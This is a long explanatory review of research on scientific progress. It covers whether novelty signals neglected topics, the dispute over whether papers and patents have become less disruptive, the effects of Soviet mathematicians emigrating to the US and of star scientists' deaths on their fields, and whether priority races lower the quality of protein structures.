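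There is also some disagreement about whether novel papers displace older ones. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, found that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely to do so, but only after ten years or more. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, however, cites evidence of a negative relationship between novelty and displacement.

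### An unusual combination is not a neglected topic

A topic is neglected when it receives little effort relative to its importance. A paper's reference list can show whether the paper combines earlier work in unusual ways, but not how many people are working on the problem or how much it matters. These findings are therefore not direct evidence for working on neglected topics, although people sometimes treat them that way.

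A paper can combine earlier work in an unusual way and still be on a crowded topic. For example, a group studying breast cancer might borrow a model from ecology that describes how species compete for food. Its paper would cite oncology and ecology journals together, which few papers do, but thousands of other researchers work on breast cancer. A paper can also be conventional and on a neglected topic. A parasitologist might study a worm that infects millions of people but that only three laboratories in the world work on, and cite the same journals as every other parasitology paper.

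Uzzi's score can make a small specialty look especially conventional. In the data for the cyclone paper, pairs of articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* occurred only 402 times in a year, but their z-score is 1,340 because articles from such a small journal would almost never appear together by chance.

Novelty and neglect sometimes overlap. The first people to work on a new topic have no literature of their own and must borrow from several others, so their papers cite unusual combinations of earlier work. As the topic develops, those combinations become common and its papers start to look conventional. The topic may still be neglected, with fifty researchers when its importance would justify five thousand, but a measure of unusual combinations no longer identifies it.

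A paper that is the first to cite a particular pair of journals together may still have little counterfactual impact, because in a crowded field several other groups may have been about to publish the same combination. If only three laboratories work on a problem, a paper that combines nothing unusual may be one that nobody else would have written for years.

Uzzi's pattern gives researchers no reason to leave a crowded field, because the papers with the highest hit rates mostly combined earlier work in very conventional ways. A researcher can follow the pattern by keeping the field's standard literature and adding a few sources from elsewhere, which avoids most of the disadvantages of changing topic. Wu found that economics papers in sparse areas became hits about as often as papers in dense ones, which is more relevant to neglected topics.

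## Has research become less disruptive, and is field growth the reason?

Chu and Evans found that papers in large fields are less likely to disrupt earlier work than papers in small ones. Most fields have grown enormously since 1945, so if size suppresses disruption, science as a whole should have become less disruptive. The best-known study of the long-run trend found such a decline, but much of the measured decline seems to come from incomplete records and longer reference lists, and the evidence that field growth caused the rest is weak.

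### The reported decline

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculated disruption scores for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010, using citations from the five years after publication. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to 0 over the same period in the physical sciences. The average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The steepest declines came early in each period.

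Average disruption scores also fell in four other collections of papers, in articles from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and among Nobel-winning papers, so an increase in poor papers is an unlikely cause. Park and colleagues also argue against a shortage of easy discoveries, because fields would probably run out of them at different times, yet scores fell in a similar way across all the broad areas of science. But a change that affects every field's records, such as better indexing, could also produce similar declines.

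"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" tested whether changing citation habits could explain the trend. It used a regression that controlled for the number of new papers in each field and year, the length of reference lists and the number of authors. It also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Over time, the real disruption scores fell further below the scores from the shuffled citations.

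The language of paper titles changed too. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" were common in the 1950s, but by 2010 "improve" and "enhance" had largely replaced them. The ratio of distinct words to total words in titles also fell, but this is weaker evidence. Doubling the number of titles doubles the total words but not the distinct ones, so the ratio falls as a field grows, even if its ideas are as original as before.

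### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets a disruption score of exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't show later papers citing its references. Suppose 30 per cent of papers from an early year and 3 per cent from a later year have no recorded references, and all other papers average 0.02 in both years. The overall average falls from 0.31 to 0.05, even though the research is no less disruptive.

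Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this is what happened. They found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the 2023 study's data, about 4 per cent of the total. A bug in the plotting software had left these papers out of the charts of score distributions, but the averages included them. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

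The public version of those data didn't include the papers' reference lists, so Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, an open database. In it, 97 per cent of papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. The researchers opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references.

They also explain why the original checks missed the problem. The regression assumed that each extra reference changes the score by the same amount, so it couldn't capture the jump between no references and one. Shuffling kept each paper's number of references, so a paper with none still scored 1, and the average fell in the shuffled data too.

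Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' own data are worse. At least 20 per cent of the SciSciNet records that Park and colleagues could match to other databases were not research. They included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which lack references because of their genre. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues opened, and had the references for 45 of those. Park and colleagues also object to excluding every paper without references, because some founding papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really had none.

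They then repeated the analysis with the critics' adjustments. After they removed papers with no references from SciSciNet, the average paper's disruption rank still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When their regression on the original data included the critics' control for having no references, disruption scores still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents.

So a decline remains, but it is much smaller. For papers, the remaining drop of 0.082 is about a fifth of the original drops in the average score, which were 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. For patents, about half of the original decline remains. With millions of papers, a decline can be statistically significant without being large enough to matter, and a drop of 15 percentile points can correspond to a tiny change in the score.

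Park and colleagues say that the decline of 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. The comparison makes the decline sound dramatic, but it also shows how little the index separates prizewinning work from the rest. The average of 0.040 seems to depend on the disputed papers that score 1. If they make up 4.3 per cent of papers, they add 0.043 to the average, so the others must average about zero.

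*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critique's title now makes a weaker claim, that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, though VUB, the critics' university, still says in an announcement that almost all of the decline disappears. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, report that the exchange has not settled the matter, partly because the Web of Science licence prevented the original team from sharing the full records. By October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise.

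### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores would probably have fallen as reference lists grew. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the lists grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, a rate that doubles their length in about 39 years. Suppose a paper has 10 references, and each is cited by seven later papers that don't cite the paper itself. The table shows what could happen if it had 20 references.

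| Version of the paper | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only its references | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 references | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 20 references | 20 | 10 | 140 | 0.06 |
| 20 references, and five papers that cited it alone now cite an added reference too | 15 | 15 | 140 | 0.00 |

The paper's idea is the same in all three rows. Later papers that cite only its references pull its score towards zero but can't change the sign. A positive score becomes negative only if papers that would once have cited the paper alone also cite its references, which becomes more likely as reference lists get longer.

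Adding papers to a field doesn't have this effect by itself, because it doesn't raise the expected number of citations to a paper or its references. The number of papers also cancels out in Petersen and colleagues' algebra, where only the length of reference lists matters. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) disagrees and attributes most of the decline to dilution by exponential growth in papers and citations. It also criticizes giving every paper equal weight, since a paper with two citations and a score of −1 then offsets one with 1,000 citations and a score of 1.

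Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of longer reference lists using *PNAS*, which published some articles in a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. These articles were much like the journal's others, except that they were longer and had longer reference lists. The comparison supported the claim that longer lists lower the disruption score. Park and colleagues' main counter-evidence is a version of the index that ignores papers citing only a paper's references and not the paper itself. On this version, real scores still fell over time, while scores in shuffled data stayed flat. But if citations are random, a paper that cites another will almost never cite that paper's references as well, so the shuffled scores should stay near their maximum however long the lists are. The flat scores therefore don't rule out longer lists as the cause.

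Petersen and colleagues found almost no trend in disruption scores among 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 after controlling for reference list length and other factors. The total change was 0.00045, or 0.06 standard deviations, and scores rose slightly after 2005. Wu and colleagues object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline. They also point out that the sample excludes papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed much of the disruptive work.

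Both objections are reasonable. The minimum of 10 references removes faulty records, but Huang and Xie's data suggest that it also leaves mainly papers with reference lists long enough to push scores close to zero. The result is good evidence that disruption has changed little since 1995 among papers with ordinary reference lists, but it can't show what happened between 1945 and 1995.

### The inventory of 105 studies

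Wu and colleagues published their inventory of studies on declining disruption in February 2026, and the large majority of the studies in it reported a decline. Three of the five authors, Park, Leahey and Funk, also wrote the 2023 paper. The team collected 1,587 works that cited any of four well-known papers on the index, including the 2023 one, and added others by hand. They kept those with original evidence on trends in any direction, even if the study was mainly about something else.

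The studies are not fully independent evidence, because most use some version of the same index and many draw on the same data. A flaw in how the index responds to reference lists would affect many of them in the same way. Wu and colleagues list 20 studies that used Microsoft Academic Graph and seven that used SciSciNet, which is built from Microsoft Academic Graph.

Evidence that doesn't rely on citations avoids this problem. An analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies found declines in disruptiveness among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. These findings have little bearing on research. Some may also have a problem similar to missing references, because the earliest items in any collection have few recorded predecessors, so they tend to look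 original. Among the woodblock prints, disruptiveness fell overall but stayed stable within individual schools of artists. The patent evidence is more relevant, though it concerns technology rather than academic fields.

The inventory also contains exceptions. Disruption rose in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014 and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. Highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially in information technology. Wu and colleagues argue that an artefact wouldn't produce this pattern, because the exceptions are often in young or quickly changing fields.

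AI papers became more disruptive while the field was growing very fast, which counts against the idea that field growth makes research less disruptive. A new method may have let researchers replace many old ones, outweighing any effect of crowding. However, AI patents became less disruptive in nearly every subcategory over the two decades to 2020.

### A falling share and a stable number

Park and colleagues found that the number of papers with disruption scores above 0.25 stayed nearly constant from 1945 to 2010, even though researchers published far more papers each year. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers was stable.

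The share of highly disruptive papers can fall even if their number stays the same. If a field publishes 100 highly disruptive papers among 10,000 in one year and 100 among 100,000 several decades later, the share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. New ideas may still be replacing old ones as often as before.

The implications for crowding depend on why the number of disruptive papers per year stayed constant. Perhaps science can absorb only so many a year, because researchers have limited attention and can't keep replacing the work they rely on. If so, another researcher adds nothing to the total, because each disruptive paper they write displaces someone else's. Alternatively, disruptive discoveries may have become harder to make, and the number held steady only because many more people were looking for them. An extra researcher would then still be useful, much as the growing number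 of chip researchers kept chip density doubling on schedule. Both explanations fit the stable number, and nobody can observe how many disruptive papers a smaller workforce would have written.

The number of highly disruptive papers may also look steady partly because of bad data. Papers with no recorded references get the highest possible disruption score, so a similar number of them each year would make the total look steadier than it is.

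Park and colleagues found that the fields producing the most disruptive papers changed considerably over the decades, which counts against the idea that each field has a fixed limit. They suggest that funding, researchers' interests and a subject's readiness for discovery may matter.

Chu and Evans's percentages don't suggest a fixed limit either. They imply that a field publishing 1,000 papers a year has about 88 in the top 5 per cent for disruption, compared with about 360 in a field publishing 10,000 and about 600 in one publishing 100,000. Growing from 1,000 papers to 10,000 adds one such paper for every 33 extra papers, while growing from 10,000 to 100,000 adds one for every 375. If these comparisons show what growth does to a field, growth keeps adding disruptive papers, but at a steeply falling rate.

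Those percentages have the same weaknesses as the long-run trend. Subjects were usually smaller in the decades with the poorest records and shortest reference lists, and both of these would raise the disruption scores of small fields. The extra papers in a large field may also be useful without displacing earlier work, for example by confirming a result or measuring something more precisely.

### Do novel papers disrupt?

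Lin, Evans and Wu found that papers combining earlier work in unusual ways eventually disrupt more. This suggests that such combinations tend to displace old ideas, which makes them a more useful sign of progress. Papers with a conventional core and a few unusual pairs of references are the most likely to be highly cited, but in their data the papers most likely to disrupt were those whose typical pair was unusual. The disruption appears slowly because early citers usually cite a paper along with its predecessors, while later ones often cite it alone.

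Two of the same researchers have since reached the opposite conclusion. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, analysed 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024 and found that more novel papers tended to be less disruptive across fields, periods and team sizes, and even between versions of the same paper. They argue that novel papers usually take a dominant idea into a new topic, whereas disruptive papers replace an idea within the same topic. They point out that a combined microwave and television would be novel but wouldn't replace either appliance. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers helped found computer science, although its seven references were all standard works of logic and mathematics.

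*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the same data, describes interviews with twenty scientists that led to a list of ten breakthrough papers. Their average disruption score was in the top 1 per cent, and each had displaced a dominant idea. Ten famous successes can't show how often displacement produces a breakthrough. The larger dataset is more informative, and in it disruptive papers tended to be close in topic to their most-cited reference.

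Longer reference lists may explain some of the negative correlation between novelty and disruption scores. A paper that cites more sources has more chances to include an unusual pair of references, which raises its novelty score, and it also tends to have a lower disruption score. If papers gain references during revision, for instance, they could look both more novel and less disruptive even though their ideas haven't changed.

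If Li and colleagues are right, a researcher who wants to overturn an idea should look for one that many people already rely on, which would often mean working in an established topic. Wu's economics data fit this poorly, because papers in sparse areas were more often disruptive, though the index may exaggerate that difference. The relationship between novelty and disruption is therefore too uncertain to guide the choice of a topic.

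### Larger teams as a rival explanation

Research teams have grown along with fields. Wu, Wang and Evans reported in *Nature* in 2019 that small teams disrupt science and technology while large teams develop existing ideas. If so, larger teams could have made research less disruptive even in fields that stayed small.

Huang and Xie reproduced this result in an October 2026 paper but attributed it mainly to larger teams citing more references. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the distribution of list lengths matched that of solo authors' papers, after which larger teams had higher disruption scores. The adjustment may go too far, because deleting references raises a paper's score and larger teams' papers lost more of them. Huang and Xie don't treat it as an estimate of a causal effect.

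They also designed a new score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. It distinguished recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers better than the standard index did, and it rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. But Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same areas and decades. Any score that rises with team size would therefore have some success at identifying prizewinners, even if it didn't measure disruption.

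Lin, Yang and Wu still defend the original finding. Petersen and colleagues, using the standard index with controls, found that the link with team size was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. It is not yet clear whether large teams are more or less disruptive than small ones. Even if small teams have an advantage, it seems too small for growing teams to explain much of the decline.

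### How much of the decline can field growth explain?

In a 2023 paper, Park and colleagues tested whether field growth explains the decline in disruption by comparing disruption scores with the stock of existing papers or patents in each field. As the stock of patents grew, patents became less disruptive, but as the stock of papers grew, papers became slightly more disruptive. For academic research, this is the opposite of what the crowding explanation predicts.

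They suggest that growth works indirectly, by leading researchers to rely on a narrower part of the literature. Over time, papers cited less diverse sources, older work, and more of their authors' own work, and all three trends were correlated with lower disruption. The explanation is plausible, but correlations can't establish it. The number of self-citations per paper would also rise as reference lists got longer, even if researchers' habits didn't change.

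Field growth probably explains only a small part of the measured decline for papers, though the controls are too crude to put a figure on it. The regression controlled for the number of new papers in each field and year, as well as for missing references, reference list length and authorship. A decline of 0.082 remained, which field size can't easily explain. Field size could account for some of the larger part that the controls removed, but in the 2023 data, leaving out papers with a score of exactly 1 removes almost the whole decline without any adjustment for field size. Growth may matter more for patents, where more of the decline remains and a larger stock is associated with lower scores.

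Historical averages can't show whether field growth made research less disruptive, because databases improved, reference lists lengthened and teams expanded while fields were growing. A better test would use fields that gained or lost researchers for reasons unrelated to how many good ideas were left in them.

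## What happens when many researchers enter a field, or its leader leaves?

A field's size can be a result of how its research is going as well as a cause. A great discovery may attract thousands of people and leave them only details to fill in, so a large field's papers could become less original even if crowding did no harm. Correlations between size and results can't separate these two explanations. Natural experiments can help, because an event such as the fall of a government or a scientist's early death changes who works in a field for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. Researchers compare people or topics that the event affected with similar ones that it didn't.

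### Soviet mathematicians in America

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied one such event. For decades, the Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' letters, restricted their travel and required special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians, cut off from each other, came to specialise in different areas. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, compared with only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

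After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Hardly anyone had expected this, so Americans hadn't chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. The émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for Americans who had been active before the collapse. In the ten most Soviet-style fields, the émigrés soon wrote about 12 per cent of the papers that established mathematicians published in America, but in the ten most American-style fields their share was less than 4 per cent.

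To measure each American's exposure, Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into 63 fields and compared the American's earlier papers with the whole of Soviet output. Their simplest overlap index is the correlation between the two sets of shares. It is 1 if the American spread their papers across fields exactly as the Soviets did, and about 0 if the two patterns were unrelated. They then fitted this equation to each person's output in each year:

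papers = person effect + year effect + experience effect + θ × after × overlap

Here "after" is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. The person effect accounts for some mathematicians always publishing more than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected everyone. θ is then the extra change from 1992 for someone with full overlap. This is a difference-in-differences design. If exposed mathematicians went from 1.0 papers a year to 0.7, and unexposed ones from 0.6 to 0.5, the estimated effect of exposure would be −0.3 − (−0.1), or −0.2 papers a year.

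### What the exposed Americans lost

With full overlap rather than none, Americans published an estimated 0.13 fewer papers a year (θ = −0.13), or about 2.2 fewer over the 17 years to 2008. Borjas and Doran describe this as a loss of around a third, since the average American published 6.8 papers in that time. But full overlap was rare. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the overlap index ranged from about −0.04 to 0.63. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students it averaged 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent.

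The papers a mathematician published in a given year also collected about 20 fewer citations with full overlap than with none. The quarter of Americans with the highest overlap wrote fewer hit papers after 1992, about 18 per cent fewer in the top 10 per cent by citations and 15 per cent fewer in the top 5 per cent. Those who coauthored with an émigré avoided this loss but didn't write more hits than before, and they may have been unusually capable to begin with.

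The exposed group's output had been rising slightly before 1990, so the fall didn't continue an earlier decline. The result also held when Borjas and Doran allowed for each field's own ups and downs from year to year, so a general loss of interest in Soviet-style mathematics is an unlikely cause. The losses had not faded 10 to 15 years later.

### Did American mathematics as a whole grow?

Borjas and Doran also estimated how much Americans would have published if the émigrés had never come. They extended each person's earlier career path to cover 1992–99, and used their fitted equation, with the effect of overlap after 1992 removed, for 1992–2008.

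| Yearly output | Predicted without émigrés | Americans | Émigrés | Actual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, 1992–99 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |
| Citations to each year's papers, 1992–2008 | 38,195 | 36,667 | 2,945 | 39,612 |

The émigrés' papers roughly filled the gap. Chance could explain the difference between each of the three totals and its prediction, so there is no evidence that the émigrés made American mathematics much larger.

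Neither prediction is a very good guide to the total, though. The one for 1992–99 was badly wrong even for the quarter of Americans with the least overlap, whom the émigrés hardly affected. They published 39 per cent more than predicted. The long-run prediction keeps the actual year effects, so if Soviet ideas had made every American mathematician a little more productive, the prediction "without émigrés" would already include that gain and the comparison would miss it. Borjas and Doran (2015) later acknowledged in *Which Peers Matter?* that studies of this type can't measure benefits that reach everyone. The comparison between exposed and unexposed Americans is much more reliable than the conclusion about the total.

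### Displaced researchers or lost ideas?

Even if the total stayed flat, the Soviet-style fields may not have been running out of ideas. Suppose a country has 100 research posts and each holder writes two papers a year. If ten equally good foreigners take ten of the posts, ten local researchers lose their posts and stop publishing, but the country still produces 200 papers a year and everyone with a post is as productive as before. The country would have had to create ten more posts to find out whether the field had good problems for 110 researchers.

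American universities created few new jobs for mathematicians. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates who worked in PhD-granting departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147, but it fell at the 82 leading institutions. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused.

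Young American mathematicians suffered most. Among those in the first ten years of their careers, people with full overlap became about three times as likely to stop publishing in any given year after 1992, relative to those with none. Borjas and Doran found a much smaller effect among people with longer careers, most of whom presumably had tenure, and on this index it could have been chance. Young mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institution if theirs hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to. This pattern suggests competition for posts rather than a shortage of good problems, which should have hurt people with secure jobs too. However, a tenured mathematician who has run short of ideas may still publish the occasional paper, and so wouldn't count as having stopped.

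The size of the long-run loss also fits simple displacement. The average American published 0.4 papers a year, so if each of the 336 émigrés displaced one average American, Americans would have lost about 134 papers a year. The table implies a loss of 149, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could be zero or twice as large. The short-run loss of 607 papers is harder to explain this way, unless the people who lost their posts were far more productive than average.

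Journal pages were limited as well. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis in 26 countries and found that exposed mathematicians lost more where more émigrés settled, and also where local mathematicians competed more for space in international journals. These two factors explained about 80 per cent of the variation among the ten largest countries, but between about 17 and 37 per cent among all 26. Ten countries are too few to give the higher figure much weight.

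Ideas can still be lost when researchers are displaced, because the people who left would have proved theorems that perhaps nobody else has proved since. Borjas and Doran point out that even a less interesting proof could have become the foundation for a more important one. But these losses come from having too few jobs, and they would be much the same if the newcomers had taken the same jobs and worked on entirely different problems.

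### Did Americans gain from Soviet knowledge?

There are clear signs that Americans used what the Soviets knew. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even the share going to papers from before the collapse, most of which Americans could have read earlier, rose about 40 per cent above its previous trend. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody in America had known how to solve.

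Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the same event to study collaboration. They found that teams grew more in the areas of theoretical mathematics where the Soviets had been strong than in those where the Soviets had been weak. They argue that the new knowledge expanded the frontier, so mathematicians needed to specialise more and combine their skills. This is evidence that Soviet work was useful, but larger teams don't necessarily produce more results.

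Students with an émigré adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others. However, émigrés supervised only about 3 per cent of students, and the students of American advisers exposed to competition from émigrés did worse. By Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, the average student's output fell slightly.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians also moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. They attribute the moves to diminishing returns, because one would expect people to move towards those fields if Soviet knowledge had mainly created new opportunities there. But a mathematician would also leave a field that still had plenty of good problems if the émigrés were likely to get its jobs. The moves therefore show that the fields became less attractive to Americans, but not necessarily that there was less left to discover.

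The Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind, by contrast, published more. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran estimate that they published about 7 per cent more papers a year for every 10 per cent of their field that emigrated. Mathematicians might have been more likely to leave fields that were already declining, so the researchers used the proportion of Jewish mathematicians in each field to predict emigration. Soviet antisemitism had given Jewish mathematicians a stronger reason to leave, whatever the state of their field.

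Losing an average co-author or a colleague in the same department had no consistent effect. But for the 5 per cent of mathematicians with the best collaborators, output fell by 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of those collaborators who left. A newcomer who works with the people already in a field may therefore help them, while one who works separately on similar problems competes with them, and it's impossible to tell which is happening from the number of people in the field alone.

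### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens when a field loses a leading scientist. Their title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

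They defined each star's subfields without using citations or co-authorship. They started with every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm from the medical database PubMed found the articles with the most similar titles, abstracts and subject terms. The paper and these related articles made up one subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, led to 72 related articles. The subfields averaged about 76 articles when the star died, which makes them tiny compared with the Web of Science subjects in most studies of field size.

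This produced 3,076 subfields. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as one by a star who died, and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields followed similar paths until the deaths.

Afterwards, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Scientists who had never published with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Overall, the number of papers in the subfield rose by an estimated 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. That estimate excludes the loss of the star's own papers.

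The additional papers were disproportionately successful.

| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily new to science. They worked on its central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by about 14 per cent, while papers that cited some did not increase.

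This is better evidence of missed opportunities than the Soviet case, because it suggests that outsiders could have done valuable work in these subfields earlier but stayed away. However, the newcomers published no more in total than comparable scientists, so they gave up work in other subfields, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been. Also, some readers who would have cited the star's next paper may have cited a newcomer's instead.

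### What keeps outsiders away?

The stars don't seem to have blocked rivals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think a star's presence was enough to discourage people from entering. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent if the star was in the more highly cited half, and by less than 4 per cent otherwise.

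The star's colleagues could apparently keep outsiders out of a subfield after the star died. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 22 per cent in subfields whose articles covered a looser range of subjects, but by only 7 per cent in tightly focused ones. The rise was 14 per cent where few of the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels, and there was no clear rise where many had. These are only correlations, and many of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

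The death made the subfield only slightly less crowded, so reduced crowding seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the subfield's papers, so a fall of a fifth in their output removed about 2 per cent of the total. The star's own papers disappeared too, but the subfield still lost few of its researchers. At least in the life sciences, then, who dominates a field seems to matter as well as how many people work in it. Outsiders may find it harder to enter a topic with few papers where one laboratory sets the direction than a larger topic without such a leader.

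## Does racing to publish first waste effort and lower quality?

The more people work on a topic, the more likely two teams are to be trying to solve the same problem. They are then in a priority race, where the first to publish gets most of the credit. The best data on these races come from structural biology, where competition seems to make scientists hurry and to lower the quality of their first results. The overall harm to science is harder to estimate, because later teams make up for much of the lost quality and duplicated work has some value.

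### Why promising projects might be rushed

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model two scientists who have the same idea for a project. Each first decides how much to invest in getting it started, and a bigger investment raises the chance of success. A scientist who succeeds then chooses a length of time, m, to work before publishing. The quality of the work, Q(m), rises towards 1 as m grows, but more and more slowly. The finished project is worth P × Q(m), where P is its potential, meaning its value if done perfectly.

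Neither scientist can see whether the other has started. Each picks the m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

where r is the rate at which the scientist discounts future rewards, π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the credit that the first and second team get per unit of the project's value. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

A project's potential, P, multiplies the whole expression, so it has no direct effect on the best m. But both scientists invest more in starting a project with high potential, so each is more likely to have a rival and publishes sooner. As a result, the projects that everyone considers most important end up with the lowest quality.

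How much researchers rush depends on how much credit they lose by coming second. Suppose a project would earn 100 points of credit at its full potential, and reaches 70 per cent of that potential after six months and 90 per cent after a year. A rival is certain to publish after nine months. If whoever publishes second gets 79 per cent of the credit they would have got for the same work by publishing first, taking the full year earns 71 points, slightly more than the 70 for publishing first at six months. If they get only 41 per cent, taking the full year earns 37 points, and rushing is clearly better.

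### Testing the model on protein structures

Structural biologists usually find a protein's shape by growing crystals, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Their projects are similar enough to compare, and the sequence of amino acids shows whether two teams were working on the same protein. The Protein Data Bank uses software to check the accuracy of every structure, which gives a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations or opinion.

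Hill and Stein looked at the first structure of each protein, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. These are the results for 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories:

| Quantity | Measure | High potential compared with low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | Citation rank predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein | 63rd percentile against 31st |
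| Competition | Whether another team had already deposited the same structure when the first one became public | 4 percentage points (60%) more likely |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | Over two months (11%) faster |
| Quality | An index of the sharpness of the data, the model's fit to them and the share of implausible angles | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

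The measure of speed leaves out the time spent growing the crystals, which can be the longest step. Any tendency of careless scientists to prefer famous proteins explains only a small part of the result, because the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when the researchers compared projects by the same senior scientist.

### Are important proteins just harder?

Important proteins could have worse structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 per cent. To account for other kinds of difficulty, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose funders pay them to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about being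 first.

Quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential in ordinary laboratories, and by 0.26 in structural genomics groups. The difference, about 0.4, is the researchers' preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They call it conservative because structural genomics groups may race a little too. But these groups also spent longer on promising proteins, which suggests that they are somewhat harder to solve.

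The comparison assumes that both kinds of laboratory face the same difficulties. But a group that can choose among thousands of proteins may drop a promising one that crystallises badly, while a laboratory that studies one disease has to work with poor crystals. That could produce part of the 0.4 difference even if no one were racing.

Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, and that whether a race actually occurred is only a rough guide to that risk. This is reasonable, since most teams don't know they are in a race until a rival publishes first. However, it leaves the evidence that racing lowers quality dependent on indirect comparisons.

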